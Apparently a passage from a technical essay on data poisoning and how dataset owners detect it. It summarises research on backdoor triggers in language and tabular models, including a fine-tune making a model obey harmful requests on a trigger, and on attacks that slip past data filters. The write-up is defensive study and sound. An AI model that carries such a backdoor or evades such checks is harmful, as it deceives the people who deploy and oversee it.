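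Choosing summaries at random is usually worse than running all of them. Suppose a forgery shows up in only one of 20 summaries, and the owner checks one at random each day. The owner would need 14 days for an even chance of picking that summary, but running all 20 would include it on the first day. Random choice makes sense when there are too many summaries to run, as with combinations of several features.

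**Independently collected features.** Collecting an extra feature independently is the strongest of the three defences, because it limits what even a fully informed attacker can change undetected. The extra feature has to be under separate control but closely related to the one it protects. A second thermometer in the same spot, with its own battery and recorder, meets both conditions. If the two thermometers share a network connection, the same intruder may be able to alter both, and a rain gauge at another site may be too weakly related to help.

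The owner should also keep the second thermometer's readings private. With a correlation of 0.8, an attacker who can't see them will disturb the relation by making changes of 0.6 standard deviations, but one who can see them may be able to make changes twice that size without disturbing it.

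## How much this protects against data poisoning

If the owner of a dataset trains a model on it, an attacker can often control the model by adding or changing a few rows. The methods described so far, however, look for columns that changed in many rows.

### The main kinds of poisoning

The AI 100-2 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their aim. To see what each kind does to a table, suppose a bank trains a model on 10,000 new loan records with 100 columns. One column is the label, which is "repaid" for half of the loans and "defaulted" for the other half. The bank also has 10,000 trusted records, and it flags differences between the new and trusted records of more than 3.48 standard errors.

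*Availability poisoning* makes the whole model worse. The simplest method is *label flipping*, which may require changing a large share of the rows. If an attacker changes 1,000 labels from "repaid" to "defaulted", the share of defaults rises from 50% to 60%, or 14 standard errors, so the bank will notice if it compares the label column like any other feature. If the attacker flips 500 labels in each direction, the share stays at 50%, but the label's correlation with every other column shrinks by a fifth. A correlation of 0.3 falls to 0.24, or about 4.6 standard errors, so comparing correlations would still reveal the change.

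*Targeted poisoning* changes the model's prediction for a few chosen cases. Five mislabelled rows may be enough to do this, and they change the share of defaults by at most 0.05 percentage points, or 0.07 standard errors. No comparison of columns can detect a change that small.

*Backdoor poisoning* trains the model to give a particular answer whenever an input contains a *trigger*, such as an unusual value in one column. The attacker adds the trigger to some training rows, gives them the desired label, and later submits a case that contains the trigger. Suppose the attacker raises the loan amount by one standard deviation in 100 rows. The column's mean then moves by 0.7 standard errors and its variance by 0.5, which are both too small to flag. If the trigger is instead a loan of exactly 7,777 dollars, a count of repeated values will show 100 copies of a number that may never occur in the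 trusted records.

In *clean-label* attacks, the attacker cannot choose the labels. For instance, anyone can upload a file to a service that collects malware samples, but antivirus programs label it. Such attacks usually need more poisoned rows, and the label column may look normal.

NIST points out that availability attacks usually show up in a model's ordinary accuracy, but backdoors usually don't. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) found in experiments on images that triggers worked 97–100% of the time, while accuracy on clean images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points.

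### A fixed number of poisoned documents

Collecting more data may not dilute the poison enough to make it harmless. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, and also trained separate models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

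Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the output's perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50.

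The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size tested and raised perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens in total, a tiny share of the data.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 1 in 95,000 |
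| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 1 in 333,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 in 619,000 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

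This is bad news for a comparison of columns. If an attacker moves k rows by δ standard deviations and each sample has n rows, the earlier formula for partly altered columns puts the change in the mean at

kδ / √(2n) standard errors.

If the number of manipulated rows, k, stays fixed, the shift in the mean shrinks relative to the standard error as the dataset grows. Moving 250 rows by 5 standard deviations shifts the mean by 8.8 standard errors in a table of 10,000 rows, by 0.9 in a table of a million, and by 0.09 in a table of 100 million. An attack that needs a fixed number of rows is therefore harder to detect in a larger dataset but no less effective.

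Text has no fixed columns, but an analyst could treat the count of each phrase as a feature. If a phrase occurs 250 times in the new text and never in an equally large trusted collection, the difference is too large to be explained by chance, but the phrase may be harmless, such as the name of a new product. The trusted collection is also likely to be much smaller than the new text. If it is a thousandth of the size, a harmless phrase that occurs 250 times in the new text would occur there only 0.25 times on average, so its absence would not be evidence of manipulation.

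The experiments don't show that such a backdoor would survive in a finished product. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it persists through realistic safety training. In another experiment, where the trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more poisoned documents.

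### Attacks on models that use tables

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL take the owner's labelled rows, called the *context*, as input each time they make a prediction, instead of training on them. A poisoned row therefore takes effect at once, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the simplest version of this attack on 30 datasets. The attacker copies the row whose prediction they want to change, gives the copy the wrong label, and replaces another row in the context with it. One copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Copies with the right label reversed almost none, so the wrong label caused the effect.

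Replacing one row in the largest contexts, which had 2,400 rows, changes the share of either label by at most 0.04 percentage points, or 0.03 standard errors if the trusted sample is the same size. The model's performance on other rows hardly changed either. Some ordinary models were also vulnerable. After training on a context with one false copy, a random forest got 98.7% of the attacked predictions wrong, while logistic regression got 1.8% wrong.

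Alparslan searched the context for exact duplicates of each row before predicting its label. This simple check found every poisoned row, but it also flagged 2% of clean test rows. It would miss a near-copy, so Alparslan also recommends limiting who can write to the table and logging the context behind each prediction.

In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Nassiri, Challa and colleagues planted triggers in the 2,000 labelled records of network traffic they gave TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL. In 10 of the records, they set chosen columns to 10 standard deviations above the mean and changed the label to "benign". The models then classified malicious traffic with the same trigger as benign 96–100% of the time. Label flipping was much less effective. At a 20% flipping rate on one of the two datasets, TabPFN-2.5 was still 98.9% accurate and TabICL 88.2%.

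Nassiri and colleagues did not test any defences, but comparing columns should catch this trigger. If the column is normally distributed, ten values 10 standard deviations from the mean raise its variance by about 11 standard errors. Network data often contain genuine extreme values, so the owner should set the threshold with a permutation test.

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes a trigger that avoids such extremes. The method turns categories into numbers according to how common each category is, then searches for one set of changes that pushes a model towards the attacker's chosen answer, with a penalty for moving rows away from each column's most common value. Any value that would fall outside a column's normal range is set to the nearest limit of that range. With 1% of the training rows poisoned, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time in most tests.

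The table shows how the defences in these studies did. For CatBack, the results are for 2% poisoned rows.

| Attack | Defence | How it works | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CatBack | Spectral signatures | removes rows with unusual representations inside the model | failed in more than 75% of cases |
| CatBack | Neural Cleanse | tries to reconstruct the trigger | flagged none of 15 poisoned models |
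| CatBack | Beatrix | looks for unusual correlations inside the model | flagged none of 15 poisoned models |
| CatBack | Fine-Pruning | removes neurons and retrains | trigger still worked over 60% of the time in 7 of 10 models |
| CatBack | Isolation Forest | looks for rows that are easy to separate from the rest | found 0 of 520 poisoned census rows |
| CatBack | DBSCAN | looks for rows outside dense clusters | found 94 of the 520, and flagged 56% of clean rows |
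| Exact copies | Duplicate search | looks for the query row in the context | found all poisoned rows |

Google's commercial AutoML service also trained on the poisoned tables without giving a warning, and the trigger worked at least 97% of the time.

### Where comparing features does help

Tajalli and colleagues did not compare the poisoned tables with trusted ones. Their attack relabels random rows, and in some cases a comparison would detect it from the relabelling alone. In the census data, 24% of people belong to the rarer class. Relabelling a random 2% of about 26,000 rows as that class raises its share by 1.5 percentage points, or 4.1 standard errors if the trusted sample is equally large. In the credit-card data, 0.2% of transactions are frauds, so relabelling 2% of the rows as fraud makes frauds about eleven times as common.

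A criminal would more likely want frauds to pass as legitimate. Relabeling randomly chosen rows as "legitimate" lowers the share of frauds only from 0.2% to 0.196%, because almost all of those rows already have that label. Any evidence then has to come from the columns with the trigger instead of the label column.

Tampered sensors are the clearest case where data poisoning and feature manipulation overlap. Some industrial plants use a model to recognise attacks, and they retrain it regularly because the plant's normal readings drift. NIST describes how an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the model later treats a real attack as normal. This poisoning alters whole columns over many rows, which is the kind of change feature comparison detects best. But the owner has to compare the new data with a fixed, older reference, not one that updates along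 with the model.

Testing each supplier's rows separately makes a dishonest supplier easier to detect. Suppose 100 suppliers each provide 100 of the bank's 10,000 rows, and one of them raises a column by one standard deviation. The column's mean in the full table moves by only 0.7 standard errors, but comparing that supplier's rows alone with the 10,000 trusted ones gives a difference of about 10 standard errors. Checking all 100 columns for all 100 suppliers takes 10,000 tests, which raises the threshold to only 4.56 standard errors. Honest suppliers may also differ from the trusted sample because they have different customers, so each supplier's own earlier data make the best reference.

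An attacker can sometimes mislead an honest supplier. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes a poisoning attack on malware detectors that works through the antivirus software used to label their training files. When the labels came from a group of 13 antivirus programs and there was no defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average. None of the defences tested stopped it consistently.

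### Filtering out suspicious rows

Most defences against poisoning examine rows. A common approach is to measure how far each row lies from the centre of its class, which is the average of all rows with that label. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) describes two versions. The *sphere* filter removes a row x with label y if

‖x − μ_y‖ > r,

where μ_y is the centre of class y and r is a chosen limit. The *slab* filter looks only along the line between the two class centres and removes the row if

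|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_other)| > s,

where μ_other is the centre of the other class and s is another limit.

Suppose loans have two standardised features, income and age. Repaid loans are centred at (1, 0) and defaulted loans at (−1, 0). Two rows labelled "repaid" lie at (−2, 0) and (1, 3). Both are 3 units from the centre of their class, so a sphere filter with a limit of 2.5 removes both. Their slab scores are 6 and 0. The slab filter removes only the first, whose label contradicts its income, and keeps the second, whose age is unusual but doesn't help separate the classes.

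If the filter computes the centres from the suspect data, poisoned rows can shift the centres. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) therefore assumes a clean initial dataset that the attacker cannot alter and computes the centres from it. A reference sample serves the same purpose, and could consist of rows that people have checked or that Meta-Sift has selected.

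In 2018, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that attackers can get past such filters by coordinating their rows. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) tested five filters:

- the sphere filter
- the slab filter
- a filter for rows that a trained model fits badly
- a filter for rows that don't fit the main patterns of variation in the data
- a filter for rows far from their five nearest neighbours.

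A filter that checks each row's distance to its five nearest neighbours is easy to fool with six identical rows, because each then has five neighbours at a distance of zero. For filters that are harder to influence, Koh and colleagues used a computer search to find the most harmful rows that would still pass. With 3% poisoned rows, the error rate of a spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier rose from 12% to 29%.

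Comparing columns may make coordinated rows easier to find, since they all shift the same columns in the same direction. In the bank's table, 300 rows that each lie 2 standard deviations above the mean in one column would raise that column's mean by 4.2 standard errors. Comparing columns would work less well for text, where each of thousands of word counts may change only slightly. An attacker who knew about the comparison could also limit the changes in the column means.

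### Spectral signatures and later attacks

A backdoor may be easier to find inside the trained model than in the raw data. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) introduced a method that looks for it there. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the same method to models of computer code. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Record each row's *representation*, the list of numbers that an inner layer of the model computes for it.
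3. Within each class, subtract the average representation and find the direction v in which the rest varies most.
4. Score each row by the square of its centred representation's component along v, and remove the rows with the highest scores.

Step 3 works because shifting some of the rows raises the variance, as it does in a single column. Suppose the poison shifts representations by 6 in a direction where the variance would otherwise be 1, and the largest variance in any other direction is 2. With 5% poison, the variance in the poison's direction rises to 2.7, so v points towards the poison. With 0.5%, it rises only to 1.2, so v points in a different direction. NIST likewise warns that cleaning the training data works best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of it.

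In the original experiments, the method often removed all the poisoned images. Retraining then brought the error rate on images with a trigger to within one percentage point of a clean model's. Later attacks are harder to catch. *RPP* (2026) reports that spectral signatures found 93% of the poisoned images in BadNets, an early attack that adds a small visible patch, but only 12% in Narcissus, a newer attack. MSPC, another detector in the same comparison, found at least 67% of the poisoned images in each of ten attacks. But it also flagged 8% to 30% of the clean ones, so most of its flags would be false if few images were poisoned.

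The method also depends on a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) reports that its best F1 score for detecting poisoned examples without a trigger was 0.34, even with 20% of the data poisoned.

Filters for text have not kept up either. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) poisoned the data used to fine-tune GPT-4.1, and the attack survived the filters applied to it. In another test, the attack survived a classifier trained on real examples of the poison, which a defender would not normally have.

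Another approach limits the damage a few poisoned rows can do, without trying to find them. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. With five parts, two poisoned rows can corrupt at most two models, so they cannot overturn a unanimous vote. Ten poisoned rows could affect all five models. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* tested this defence with five parts, and it was among the defences that did not consistently stop the attack.

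### Looking for single altered entries

Row filters have trouble detecting a row that is wrong in only one place. Suppose a table has 100 independent, standardised columns. A genuine row's squared distance from the centre is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. Moving one entry by 5 standard deviations adds about 25, so the row's total is still not unusual. But the entry stands out in its own column, because fewer than one in a million normally distributed values are that extreme.

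*Cellwise* methods from robust statistics examine the table entry by entry. Checking each column separately is quick, but as *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) points out, it reliably finds only rather extreme values. Rousseeuw and Van den Bossche proposed the first method that also uses the correlations between columns, DetectDeviatingCells, in *Detecting deviating data cells* (2016). In outline:

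1. Put every column on a common scale, using measures of centre and spread that a few wild values can't distort.
2. For each column, find the other columns that are closely correlated with it.
3. Predict each entry from the values of those columns in the same row.
4. Flag the entry if the difference between its actual and predicted values is unusually large.

Suppose the greenhouse's south thermometer normally reads one degree above the north one, give or take half a degree, and somebody changes one south reading from 25 to 20. A reading of 20 is ordinary for that column, and with hundreds of rows the change hardly affects the column's mean. But the north thermometer reads 24 at that moment, so the predicted south reading is 25, and the altered value is five degrees below it, ten times the usual difference. With only two thermometers, the method could not identify which one was wrong.

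An owner with a trusted sample can improve on this by fitting the method to the reference and then applying it to the query. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package for robust statistics, supports this. Fitting to the reference helps when a whole column is wrong. If every south reading in the query were five degrees low, a method fitted to the query would treat the new gap between the thermometers as normal, whereas one fitted to the reference would flag nearly every entry in that column.

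The positions of the flagged entries can also suggest a cause. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (2017) describes glass samples measured at many wavelengths, where the wavelengths of the deviating entries revealed which chemical elements caused the deviations.

Flags on single entries include many false alarms. With a cut-off that 1% of genuine entries exceed, a table of 10,000 rows and 100 columns gives about 10,000 false flags, or 100 per column. But the owner can compare each column's flag count in the query with its count in the reference. Suppose somebody moves 60 entries in one column by 2 standard deviations, and the column has a correlation of 0.995 with another. The column's mean changes by 0.8 standard errors and its variance by 1.2, too little to notice. Yet each altered entry is about 20 times further from its predicted value than usual, so the method flags all 60. The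 column's count rises from about 100 to 160, an increase of 4.2 standard errors.

A cellwise method can find a manipulated column even when few of its rows have changed. However, it needs other columns that are closely related to the manipulated one, and a careful attacker can choose false values that agree with them. *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (2019) introduced a related method, cellHandler, which works better on several coordinated errors in one row but is slower and requires stronger assumptions about the data. Neither method helps against Alparslan's mislabelled copies, because their features are all genuine.

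### Threats and defences compared

The table compares what each approach can be expected to find. "Feature comparison" includes the label column and the relations between columns, and assumes a clean reference sample of similar size.

| Threat | Feature comparison | Row filters | Cellwise methods | Other defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sensor or supplier falsifies a column in many rows | good, especially supplier by supplier | poor | good if fitted to the reference | a second, independent source |
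| Somebody flips many labels | good | partial | poor | monitoring the model's accuracy |
| A few mislabelled rows target one prediction | none | partial, but a duplicate search finds exact copies | none | limits on who can write to the table |
| A trigger uses extreme values | good | good | good | checks on permitted ranges |
| A trigger stays within normal ranges | partial, depending on the label and the share of rows | poor against CatBack | possible if the trigger breaks relations between columns | provenance records |
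| Coordinated rows degrade the model | possible if they shift the same columns | poor | possible if they break relations between columns | monitoring the model's accuracy |
| 250 documents in a huge collection of text | none in practice | uncertain | not applicable | provenance records, further clean training |
| Somebody alters a few entries in one column | poor | poor | good if related columns exist | hashes, if the change came after they were recorded |
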